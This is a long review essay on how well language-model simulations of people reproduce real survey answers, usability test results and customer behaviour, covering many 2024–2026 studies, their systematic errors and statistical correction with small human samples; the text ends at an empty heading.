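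The researchers adjusted the method's reference sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so they don't know how well the same sentences would work for other surveys or products. The models probably learned a lot about toothpaste from online reviews and forums, and they may know much less about a new kind of product. The simulated shoppers also reproduced differences by age and income better than differences by gender, region or ethnicity.

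A realistic spread of answers doesn't show that a simulation can rank products. When the researchers removed the personal details from Gemini's prompts, its answers matched the real spread even better, and its average rating across all surveys was 4.0, the same as real people's. But its ranking score fell from 92 to 50 percent. Without a persona, Gemini rated nearly everything highly, as people in these surveys do, and its ratings depended too little on what distinguished one product from another.

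### Why saying you would buy something isn't buying it

Real people rated the products about 4 out of 5 on average, and that average hardly varied between surveys. Shoppers obviously don't buy nearly every product described to them. Survey respondents can say yes without spending any money, and the question doesn't mention the rival brand on the shelf or the half-full tube at home. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that simulated shoppers can't fully capture budgets, culture or exposure to marketing.

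Survey ratings might still predict which products sell best, but this study has no sales data to test this. A company could check by simulating ratings for products it launched after the model's training data ended, then comparing those ratings with sales.

Popular AI also describes a 2026 study by the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions, in which simulated and real consumers chose the same brand about 79 percent of the time. The simulated consumers had more positive attitudes to brands than the real ones and differed less from one another. The 79 percent may overstate how well the model simulates consumers because, as with the Chilean questions about trust, a model can score well by always giving the most popular answer.

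### Usability tests

A first-click test is one of the simplest usability tests. People see a picture of a web page and a task, such as activating a membership, and click where they would start. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) collected 12 such studies that organisations had run for their own purposes, with 45 tasks and 3,431 participants. They gave GPT-4.1 the pictures, a list of clickable areas and a description of the participants, and asked it how many people would click on each area.

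GPT-4.1 and people clicked most often on the same area in 71 percent of tasks, but their overall click patterns differed significantly in 53 percent. People clicked on nine different areas per task on average, and the model on about five. The model usually put the great majority of its clicks on one area, whether or not that area was the right answer.

The missing clicks are often the ones a designer most needs to see. GPT-4.1 mostly left out clicks where people confused two similar labels, tried a banner that wasn't a link, or gave up and went to the contact page. It also invented clicks, for example on social media buttons that nobody used. A designer who relied on it might fix a button that worked and leave a confusing label alone.

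Changing the personas or the model's randomness, or switching to GPT-5.2, made little difference. Kuric and colleagues conclude that models can't be trusted with more complex tests either. I think this goes too far, because an agent that clicks through a real site can see the results of a wrong click and change course, as people do. All three researchers work for UXtweak, which sells tools for research with real users.

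In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025), ten people carried out tasks in a language-learning app or a travel app and explained each step. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same in 16 runs.

| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Possible problems noted, on average | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

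The people found ten possible problems in total, and the models found three across all their runs. One reason is that people explored. Someone looking for a German podcast tried several tabs to see what was in them, while the models went straight to the most likely one. People also misremembered. One participant looked for the weekly goal setting in the wrong place because she thought she had seen it there earlier. The models had a complete record of every previous screen.

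Some of this competence came from the researchers' instructions. With a simple early prompt, the model tried to find a lesson on ordering food by clicking an advertisement for the full set of courses. Zhong and colleagues then told it to list every plausible next step and rate each one, which made it reliable but less like a distracted person. Developers need an agent that can get through the app, but each improvement in its navigation may hide another problem that would stop a real user.

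A more promising approach is to have the model go through the app and also predict where people will struggle. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how confusing each screen was, and the odds that a person had trouble were about 5 to 7 times higher on screens it rated as confusing. The ratings were much less predictive when the model saw single screens without going through the app. So a model that has no trouble with an app may still be able to predict where people will, if it is asked to.

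### Missed problems and false alarms

A tool that finds most of the real problems is only useful if it doesn't also report too many false ones. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier system, SimUser, whose simulated users found 80 percent of the usability problems that 48 people had found. We can't tell from that figure how many of the other problems it reported were false.

In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out 145 sessions on the live websites of British banks and fashion retailers, and a model turned the results into 1,200 suggested improvements. A judge model rated 48 percent of them useful. In a smaller comparison, the share rated useful was 45 percent for agents that could see the pages, 24 percent for agents that read only the pages' code, and 14 percent for a model that read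 the home page's code without using the site. Using the site therefore helps a lot, and a session cost only about 48 cents. But the judge agreed only moderately with the three people who checked a sample (a kappa of 0.48), and the researchers didn't compare the suggestions with problems that real users had.

Models also report false problems when they inspect a design as an expert would, without playing a user. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), 24.3 percent of the problems that GPT-4o reported weren't real. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) also found that the models reported many non-problems, but they were better than human experts at spotting small layout errors and didn't get worse as the work went on.

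Training may reduce the errors. Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026), in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, had a coding agent build imitation websites and then damage them in known ways, such as hiding important buttons. They trained agents to score the damaged versions lower, and also trained them on designers' judgments of which sites were easier to use. The best trained model beat much larger models without this training. This teaches an agent to judge a site, but the agent may still not have trouble in the same places a person would.

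The most favourable comparison comes from researchers at Walmart. In *AI Personas for UX Research in Large Scale Retail*, Sharma, Phatak and colleagues asked 16 simulated shoppers about a planned button called "Quick Add with AI" and compared their answers with those of 150 people. Both groups worried that the button would add the wrong brand, and both wanted suggestions instead of automatic additions. The researchers don't report how many concerns the two groups shared.

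They argue that a few simulated shoppers are enough because of a well-known formula for human testers:

share of problems found = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ

Here L is the share of problems that one tester finds, and n is the number of testers. If L is 31 percent, five testers find about 84 percent. But the formula assumes that testers find problems independently and that all problems are about equally easy to find. Simulated testers share one model's blind spots, as simulated poll respondents do, so 500 simulated testers who never forget where a setting is won't find a problem caused by forgetting.

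A master's thesis at the Swedish recruitment-software company Teamtailor may give a fair summary of how human and model-based user research compare in practice. For *Contrasting LLM-Assisted and Traditional UX Research in a B2B SaaS Environment*, Larsson and Lindén Malmberg (2026) surveyed 437 people and ran seven usability tests. Separately, a system of models analysed customer feedback on the existing product and had simulated users evaluate a redesign. The two approaches produced 51 different findings and agreed most on the most serious problems. Human research was better at showing what the product lacked, and the models were better at finding patterns spread across many customer messages. Both approaches misread some things.

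### Interviewing simulated users

Companies also interview users about their needs and past experiences. ArnoldIT's *Market Research Shortcut* (2024) describes a test by Maria Rosala and Kate Moran of Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy. They asked the same questions of real people and simulated users, some from a company called Synthetic Users and some they made with ChatGPT.

According to ZURB, a design company, the simulated users said they had finished every course they took. Real people gave answers such as "three out of seven", and explained that they had changed jobs or that the material wasn't what they needed. A company could not have used the simulation to learn why people abandon its courses, because none of the simulated users said they had abandoned one. ZURB also warns that simulated users tend to praise whatever idea the interviewer presents.

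A company can't correct for this by lowering every simulated rating. In Kuric and colleagues' follow-up questions, the simulated ratings clustered near the top of the scale whatever the question, while real ratings ranged from near-unanimous to sharply divided. But the model sometimes underestimated how willing people were to recommend a product.

### Simulated customers for AI assistants

The standard test of customer-service assistants is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A model plays the customer and writes to the assistant, following instructions such as returning one item and exchanging another. The assistant can look things up and make changes in a database, and must follow the company's rules. The assistant passes if the database ends up in the correct state and its replies contain the information the customer needed.

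Researchers can measure how realistic simulated customers are by having people play the same role. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that the researchers tried as customers. Its highest success rate was 77.8 percent, which means about two fifths fewer failures than with people.

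The conversations show why. A real customer might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated one gives a full name, email address, order number and date straight away. About 29 percent of people's messages were very short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, and people in 15 percent. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulated customers often politely tried another way. Testing with simulated customers therefore hardly checks whether an assistant can ask for missing details or calm someone down.

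Models also give more favorable ratings. After each conversation, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant much higher than people did on being human-like and higher on willingness to use it again, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was done.

τ-bench's own pass-or-fail grade isn't a reliable substitute for customers' opinions either. People thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 percent of those marked as successes. Customers are sometimes wrong, since they may not notice that the assistant has changed the wrong order. But an assistant can also solve the problem in a way the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate.

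### Errors that cancel out, and people the simulation leaves out

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, show that the choice of simulated customer can matter as much as the choice of assistant. GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant on the shop tasks was 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. Someone comparing two published scores might easily attribute that difference to a better assistant.

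They then gave 18 of these tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen three tasks at each of six success rates with simulated customers, from 0 to 100 percent, so the simulated average was 50 percent. American participants averaged 45.2 percent, which was close to the simulated average because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Americans succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where the simulated customers had always failed, but only 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where the simulated customers had succeeded 60 percent of the time.

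The first gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a task may fail five times in a row by chance and do better if the researchers rerun the same simulation. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the second gap.

The average also hid differences between customers. The assistant succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though the 33.4 percent comes from only 22 people. A developer who tests only with a model's usual polite, standard English wouldn't discover these differences.

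Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. The assistant alone was at fault in 49 percent of the conversations with simulated customers, but in only 24 percent of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault. This suggests that people make more mistakes than simulated customers, and a good assistant should help fix them. But these people were acting out written instructions, and forgetting an instruction is different from forgetting what you want, so real customers might make fewer of these mistakes and perhaps more of other kinds.

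The same pattern appears in medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, people and simulated patients consulted the same chatbots about medical scenarios. The simulated patients were better on average at deciding what to do. They were also strangely consistent, and in 26 of 30 cases they were right either every time or never. They poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, when the simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about 3 points higher.

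Telling a model to act more like a person doesn't reliably make it do so. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to a simulated customer's prompt, some habits became more realistic, but the model's overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic either.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that developers also use simulated customers in training. An assistant trained with customers who always volunteer their order number may never learn to ask for it.

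Neither τ-bench study directly tests whether simulated customers would identify the better of two assistants, which is what developers care about most. As with treatment effects, the simulation's errors would cancel if they were the same for both assistants. They are less likely to cancel when one assistant's main advantage is handling vague or angry customers, because the simulation includes few of them.

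### Bodies, habits and money

Some problems appear only when people use the actual product. Someone with a tremor may keep hitting the button next to the one they want. Someone who has used the old version of an app for ten years will reach for the menu where it used to be. Someone about to send their rent money may stop and read the screen three times. A model can describe these people, but it has no hands, no habits from using the old version and no money at risk. Kuric and colleagues' model produced complaints about small text, but they were generic and made up.

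The Walmart comparison found this kind of gap even when the simulated shoppers raised the right concerns. Real people paused and reread the screen, reacted to prices, and favored familiar brands. Simulated shoppers gave tidy reasons for hesitating and sometimes assumed they knew how the button worked.

However, the tests with human participants also miss much of this. Zhong and colleagues' participants told a researcher over a video call where to click, so they could not tap the wrong thing by accident. The people playing τ-bench customers pretended to return items they had never bought. A company that wants to learn about habits and money has to watch people use the product for their own purposes, so it may lose less information than it seems by replacing paid testers with models.

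Tests that could harm people are an exception, because a model's lack of feelings can be an advantage there. *SusBench* (2025) tested whether agents fall for dark patterns, which are designs that trick users, for example into buying extras. The agents were a useful stand-in for young, well-educated people who often shop online, and the test didn't require exploiting vulnerable people. But agents don't get tired or upset, and dark patterns probably work best on people who are.

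### Testing medical devices

The case for human testers is strongest when a mistake could injure someone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, may want to see results from human factors validation testing, in which people similar to the intended users try the device under realistic conditions. In May, the FDA (2026) announced final guidance on what manufacturers should submit.

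What the FDA expects depends on the risk. It pays special attention to critical tasks, which it defines as those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all, such as setting the dose on a drug pump. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) explains that the earlier draft put a new device with critical tasks straight into the category that calls for test data. In the final version, the manufacturer first considers how long people have used similar controls, how complicated the controls are and how well existing safeguards work, so some devices with critical tasks may not need new test data.

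These are recommendations. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA's distinction between recommendations, which manufacturers "should" follow, and requirements, which they "must" follow. A manufacturer could in principle test with simulated users instead, but it would have to convince reviewers that a model makes the same dangerous mistakes as a tired nurse. The evidence from websites and shops suggests that models make fewer mistakes than real users.

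Models can still help earlier in development. *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* reports on using ChatGPT to inspect a program for planning radiotherapy. Most of the problems it found were minor, but they gave developers and users something to discuss. The researchers call the method "complementary to standard usability testing, not a substitute".

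## Where do simulated people systematically differ from real ones, and why?

Simulated poll respondents, digital twins and test customers make many of the same mistakes across different models and questions. They vary less than real people do, and they often get the differences between groups wrong. Their answers can also change when a researcher rearranges a prompt without changing its meaning. Training models on survey data reduces some of these mistakes, which probably have several causes.

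### Too little variety

In a 2024 study, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT rate political and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) as if it were each respondent to the American National Election Studies. The average ratings all fell within one standard deviation of the real averages, which isn't a demanding test, but the simulated ratings varied much less than the real ones. About 48 percent of the links between people's traits and their ratings differed significantly from the real links, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

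The Federal Reserve Bank of New York regularly asks American households how much inflation they expect. An article in Towards Data Science describes a simulation of these households using Meta's Llama 3. The median simulated answer was within a percentage point of the real one, but 95 percent of the simulated answers fell within a narrow band, while real households disagree a lot. Hardly any simulated households expected prices to rise by 10 percent, so a central bank couldn't use the simulation to learn how many real people do.

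Simulated people often almost never give answers that are common among real people. When Suchecki and Florès simulated 14,000 Europeans, 20.1 percent of the real people said they were "not at all interested" in politics, compared with 0.1 percent of the simulated ones. About a third of the real people said they were "quite interested", but Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that answer for 80 percent of the people it simulated and GPT-5-mini for 89 percent. Across all 15 questions, the most popular answer got about 30 percent of the real responses and 46 percent of the simulated ones.

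Simulated answers aren't always closer together than real ones, though. On six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers had the larger variance. But a large variance can come from only a few distinct opinions, as when a simulation puts half of its people at 2 and half at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

### The respondent coverage gap

A simulation can match the real totals for every question and still combine answers in ways that nobody in the real group does. Researchers who check one question at a time would miss this error. Suppose half of a group of women go to church every week, and the other half say religion doesn't matter to them. A simulation could get both totals right while half of its churchgoers say religion doesn't matter to them.

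Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure of this problem called the respondent coverage gap:

1. Give real and simulated people the same 100 questions, and define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers.
2. For each real person, find the simulated person with the most similar answers and record the distance.
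3. Find the distance within which 95 percent of the real people have a simulated match.
4. Divide it by the distance within which 95 percent of the real people have a match among the other real people.

If these distances are 0.30 and 0.25, the gap is 0.30 / 0.25, or 1.2. A gap of 1 means the simulated people cover the real population as well as another sample of real people would.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on two surveys of Americans, comparing real and simulated people within groups such as women in their thirties. They also tried statistical methods that use no language model. The simplest one draws each answer separately from the real totals for the group, so it can easily produce a weekly churchgoer who says religion doesn't matter.

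| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random draws that preserve how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Random draws, each answer separate | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, adjusted to match the real totals | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

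All six models did worse than separate random draws. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the random draws start from the real answers of the people being simulated. But on the World Values Survey, adjusting the models' answers to match the real totals removed a little less than half of the excess over 1 (last row). The rest comes from how the models combine answers within each person.

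The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B and two Google models produced people close to the most typical respondents and left out unusual ones. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano and two others also produced people unlike any real respondent. More capable models, such as GPT-5.4, usually had smaller gaps but moved further toward typical people. None did as well as the random draws that preserved pairs.

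Simulating more people narrows the gap very slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, separate random draws reached a gap of 1.00, but three open models were still at 1.09 to 1.13. If the trend continued, these models would need at least 500,000 simulated people to cover 100 real ones.

One reason may be that simulated people's opinions fit together too neatly. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared answers from 28 models with real people's answers to 52 questions about attitudes. A real person's view on gun control helps predict their view on taxes, but plenty of people hold unusual combinations. Simulated people's views were much more tightly linked. Suchecki and Florès estimate that real answers to their 15 questions vary along nearly ten independent dimensions, and simulated answers along about five.

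### Do simulations flatten groups or exaggerate them?

Studies disagree about whether simulations make groups too similar or too different. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models shrink or even reverse differences in attitudes between groups, especially religious and ethnic groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on two large surveys and found that they exaggerated group differences in attitudes linked to identity. Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026) reports that the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. For example, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across political groups, but the simulated answers depended heavily on politics.

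Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, also found that models exaggerate party differences. They placed real and simulated Americans on a left–right scale based on their answers to 30 policy questions. All but one of the 27 models put Democrats and Republicans further apart than they are, and most at least doubled the gap. Smith also reports exaggerated differences at Pew, but the simulation by Morris and colleagues made the two parties too similar.

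A single habit can produce both errors. Suppose a model gives every simulated person the most common answer in that person's group. The table shows what happens to two yes-or-no questions, with the percentages who say yes:

| | Younger people | Older people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, real | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Question A, simulated | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Question B, real | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
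| Question B, simulated | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The simulation exaggerates the gap between groups when their most common answers differ, and erases it when they are the same. If the groups are the same size, it still gets the overall result on question A exactly right. Real models are less extreme, but Li, Li and Qiu (2025) found something close to this on abortion and immigration. The models they tested gave one answer an extreme probability in 80 to 100 percent of demographic groups, while only 30 to 40 percent of groups in the real data were so one-sided.

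This may also explain a result from the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, which Pipeline Mag describes. The consultancy asked 604 professionals and 120 simulated ones a question about terminology. About 70 percent of the real people and 84 percent of the simulated ones used terms from user experience (UX) design. Among product managers, the share was lower for real people, at 44 percent, but higher for simulated ones, at 93 percent. Real people gave more than 50 different answers, so a UX term could easily have been the most common answer even among product managers, although most of them used something else.

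Models can also miss why groups differ. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) includes a question about how long people keep their windows open. The simulated respondents showed almost no difference between residents of a city and its surrounding county (0.07 standard deviations), while real city residents kept their windows open longer (0.41). The simulation also had Black respondents keeping windows open for much less time than white respondents (0.41 standard deviations), while the real difference was small and in the other direction (0.11). The researchers suggest that access to air conditioning may play a part, which a list of demographic traits doesn't show.

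### When the average is a better guess

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models' answers for demographic groups with the groups' own answers in ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's overall average. The average has an advantage because it is known only after the survey has been run. But a researcher who already has the overall results would estimate the groups' answers more accurately with the average than with a model.

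A model can be less accurate than simply guessing the overall average for every group, even if it gets the difference between groups right. If 45 percent of one group and 55 percent of another say yes, guessing 50 percent for both is off by 5 points for each group. A model that predicts 57 and 67 percent gets the difference exactly right but is off by 12 points for each group.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this kind of error with six models on 60 questions in 12 countries. Disagreement among the models was a useful sign that their estimates for a group were wrong, and a better sign of errors in the estimated difference between two groups. Zerhoudi attributes this to errors the models share, which don't show up as disagreement but often cancel when two groups are compared, as they can in a simulated experiment. Estimating the shared error from some groups and subtracting it from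 the predictions for others improved those predictions.

Ratto found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Depending on the topic, they sometimes understated differences between groups and sometimes exaggerated them, and different models could distort the same group's answer to the same question in different ways. The models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no job.

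Ratto's results also conflict with those in *Necessary for What?*, which reports that models preserve group differences in people's circumstances. Ratto reports that they erase differences in access to services and other lived experience. Whether models preserve a difference may depend on the circumstance. For example, a model can guess from a low income that someone struggles with bills, but not that the nearest clinic has closed.

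### Cultural taste

Music is a good test because people's tastes are often surprising. *Tastes without distinction* had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek answer as the people in a 2012 American survey of 17 musical genres. The prompts listed traits such as age, race, sex, education and income, and the models said whether the person liked to listen to genres such as classical, country, rap and reggae.

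The simulated people liked too many genres. This is consistent with product tests, where simulated customers were polite and enthusiastic. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) also cites work in which models drift toward a very active "positive average person". The researchers found that the errors weren't well explained by people being unlike the wealthy, educated Westerners common in training data.

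The simulations also distorted which genres go together and who likes them. They skewed the link between age and taste toward youth, reproduced class differences that have faded, and exaggerated differences between men and women and between races. A record company could probably learn little from them about which listeners to approach, and the simulated listeners' extra enthusiasm would make almost any genre look promising.

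### Changes that shouldn't matter

A persona prompt has to list traits such as age and education in some order, even though they have no natural order. Shor and colleagues took 200 real people, shuffled the order of the traits in their prompts 100 times without changing the traits themselves, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 30 policy questions each time.

The share who supported allowing abortion only in cases such as rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 percent. Support for cutting police spending ranged from 36 to 52 percent. The range was at least 10 percentage points on 13 of the 30 questions and at least 6 points on all of them.

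These are the extremes of 100 attempts, so a typical change is much smaller. The results for a question usually had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so two random orders would differ by 2 or 3 points on average. Some of that could come from random sampling of the model's output. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may be steadier. Still, someone who tries several prompts and keeps the most plausible-looking result could shift a poll by a lot without noticing. Averaging over many orders would remove most of this variation.

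The order of the answer options also affects how models respond. Shor and colleagues describe work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models favoured options labelled "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to remove this bias, the models' answers became nearly random.

The amount of detail in a persona also affects the result. If a researcher asks a model about women in general, and then separately about younger and older women, the estimates for the two age groups should average out to the estimate for all women. Li, Li and Qiu found that models' estimates often don't, so a researcher can get a different result for women just by dividing them differently.

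### Learning from text instead of people

Language models learn from text, and how often an opinion appears in text doesn't match how many people hold it. Someone furious about immigration may post about it every day, while someone with no interest in politics rarely writes about it. That could explain why simulated people almost never say they are "not at all interested" in politics.

Inflation provides a partial test. Journalists report the typical household's forecast far more often than the forecasts of individual households, so a model could know the median without knowing how widely people disagree. The inflation simulation study used methods that make a model forget things by training it to make certain text less likely, and the simulated answers then varied more. This suggests that the model had been repeating remembered figures, although this kind of training can also change a model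 in other ways.

Models also seem to link traits to answers that are close to them in meaning. Suchecki and Florès measured how much each trait in their prompts contributed to the predictable part of real and simulated answers. Caring about nature accounted for 25 percent of the predictable part of real people's answers about feeling personally responsible for reducing climate change, compared with 62 percent for GPT-5-mini. A belief in equal treatment accounted for 14 percent for real people and 67 percent for GPT-5-mini when the question was whether the government should reduce income differences. The best single predictor of real people's answers to both questions was the country they lived in, which has no obvious connection in meaning to either question.

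### Post-training

Post-training may teach a model to settle on one acceptable answer. Comparisons of models before and after this training provide the best evidence. Kirk and colleagues (2024), cited by Suchecki and Florès, found that models trained on human feedback gave much less varied outputs than models trained only on example answers. Lyman and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to behave acceptably suppresses minority opinions, and Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that training on human feedback made models' opinions match those of American groups less closely.

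So post-training very probably reduces variety. Its share of the errors in current simulations is harder to estimate, because companies rarely release their best models in both the versions from before and after post-training. Suchecki and Florès note that the earlier findings don't prove that post-training narrowed the answers in their own experiment.

Post-training might also explain why the average answer shifts. In their experiment, the people simulated by both Gemini and GPT-5-mini were more interested in politics, more worried about climate change, more in favour of redistribution and less religious than real people. On average, the simulated answers to a question were off by about half a standard deviation. Socially acceptable answers like these could also come from the training text. But when asked whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's simulated people were too suspicious and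 GPT-5-mini's were too trusting, which is easier to explain if each company's post-training leaves its own bias.

### Personas that determine too much

Suchecki and Florès argue that the traits in a persona prompt influence a model's answers far more than the same traits influence a real person's. They scaled the variance of real people's answers to 1, and the 31 traits in the prompt accounted for 0.19 of it. Among simulated people, the same traits produced a variance of 0.62 with Gemini and 0.47 with GPT-5-mini, or 3.2 and 2.4 times as much.

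The effect was strongest on questions such as whether children should learn obedience, where the persona alone made simulated people differ more (1.22) than real people do for all reasons combined. Real people with the same values disagree because of how their parents raised them, what happened last week and much else that isn't in the prompt. The model bases its answers only on the prompt and applies it too consistently.

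To test whether the traits caused the answers, the researchers removed the three most influential traits for each question from 1,000 prompts. This eliminated about half of the variation that the persona had produced. The model then relied on a few of the remaining traits, but these made up for only 14 to 19 percent of the lost variation.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a similar problem by changing one demographic trait at a time. Models changed their answers in response to every trait in the prompt, even traits that make no difference to real people's answers. A company testing whether its loan adverts appeal equally to men and women could therefore find a gap that doesn't exist among real people. This over-reaction would exaggerate differences between the groups mentioned in the prompt. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that digital twins were too similar to one another,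 even when given hundreds of a person's real answers. More detail about a person doesn't necessarily fix either problem.

### Assumptions about countries

A simulated Norwegian's answers may reflect the model's assumptions about Norway more than the attitudes of any individual Norwegian. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested this with two open models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries.

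Suchecki and Florès report that when a model was given people's personal traits but not the name of their country, its simulated national averages had practically no correlation with the real ones (−0.03 for the typical question). Adding the name raised the correlation to 0.52. This suggests that countries differ mainly because similar people answer differently in different places, rather than because some populations are older or better educated. The name supplied nearly all of the information about national differences, but it hardly helped the model predict individuals.

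Averaging real results from neighbouring countries estimated a country's level more accurately than the models did. Recent surveys from nearby countries, if there are any, might therefore be a better guide to what the Portuguese think about immigration. A model is more useful where nobody has run a survey, but nobody can check its estimates there.

Models don't always give too much weight to a person's country. When Suchecki and Florès gave models people's personal values as well as their country, the country accounted for only 9 percent of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers and 14 percent of Gemini's, compared with 32 percent for real people. Models may therefore rely less on their assumptions about a country when the prompt contains something closer in meaning to the question.

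### Knowledge that stops at a date

Every model's training data ends at some point, which probably explains Verasight's large error on the strike in Venezuela. Adding recent news to the prompts didn't help, and information about an event doesn't necessarily include how people reacted to it.

But the cut-off date can't explain most of the errors in this section. The music survey dates from 2012, and Shor and colleagues chose policy questions from 2021 so that every model's training data would cover that year. The models still exaggerated the gap between the parties and overstated how much music people like. A more recent model might be right about Venezuela and still make the other mistakes.

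### What training on survey data fixes

Researchers can train a model further on real survey results, which is called fine-tuning. Suh and colleagues (2025) started with models that hadn't gone through post-training and taught them to give each answer the same probability as its share of real responses. Suppose 70 percent of a group say yes. For each group and question, the penalty is

penalty = −(0.7 × ln(model's probability of yes) + 0.3 × ln(model's probability of no))

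If 70 percent of real respondents answer yes, a model that gives yes a probability of 70 percent gets a penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible, while a model that gives it 99 percent gets 1.39. The training therefore penalizes a model for putting nearly everyone on the most popular answer. This training improved predictions for groups and topics that weren't in the training data.

Fine-tuning can also help models capture differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a small model that can run on a laptop and was trained on European surveys without any individual records. On questions it hadn't trained on, about 4.5 in every 100 simulated people would have had to change their answers to match the real results, compared with 5.1 for a statistical model and 5.6 when every group was given the national average. By contrast, the untrained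 models in Ratto's study did not beat the average. The small model also got the direction of group differences right 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the statistical model. But two commercial models without this training got it right 81 and 83 percent of the time, and they were more accurate than the small model on a separate set of new questions.

There is less evidence that fine-tuning makes simulated individuals more realistic. Cao and colleagues (2025) found that training on the World Values Survey improved predictions by 34 percent, but all of the models' predictions still varied less than real answers. Fine-tuning also made Ahn and colleagues' digital twins worse at predicting individuals. Kumagae and Kaneko didn't test fine-tuned models, so we don't know whether fine-tuning reduces the respondent coverage gap. A model could learn the right share of answers to every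 question and still combine those answers in ways that real people don't.

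## How much can a small human sample correct a simulation?

If a simulated poll finds 60 percent support for a policy, the pollster can ask 200 real people the same question, measure how wrong the simulation was about them, and subtract that error from the 60 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues named this method prediction-powered inference in 2023, and researchers often call the subtraction rectification. The method is good at removing a simulation's consistent errors. But the simulation adds useful information to the 200 real answers only if it can predict how people's answers differ, and most simulated respondents do this poorly.

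### How the correction works

Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of a city's adults support a new bus lane. The pollster asks 200 adults chosen at random, and 100 say yes. A model then simulates those same 200 people, plus 100,000 other adults whose age, education and so on the pollster has on file. In the simulation, 60 percent of the whole city supports the lane, but only 56 percent of the 200 do. The estimate is

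estimate = real mean + w × (simulated mean for everyone − simulated mean for the people also asked)

where w is a weight, usually between 0 and 1. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 50 + (60 − 56), or 54 percent. Another way to get this number is to notice that the simulation was 6 points too high for the 200 people and subtract 6 from 60.

A consistent bias cancels out. If the model had made everyone 10 points more favourable, the two simulated means would be 70 and 66, and the estimate would still be 54. The 4-point difference remains, probably because the 200 people happened to include slightly fewer supporters than the city as a whole, so the estimate moves up to compensate.

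The estimate should move less if the model is bad at identifying supporters. The best weight for the simulated answers is the slope of the line that best predicts real answers from simulated ones. When the two sets of answers are about equally spread out, this slope is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.7 gives an estimate of 52.8 percent, and a correlation of 0.2 gives 50.8 percent, which is close to the estimate from the real answers alone.

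### What 200 real answers become worth

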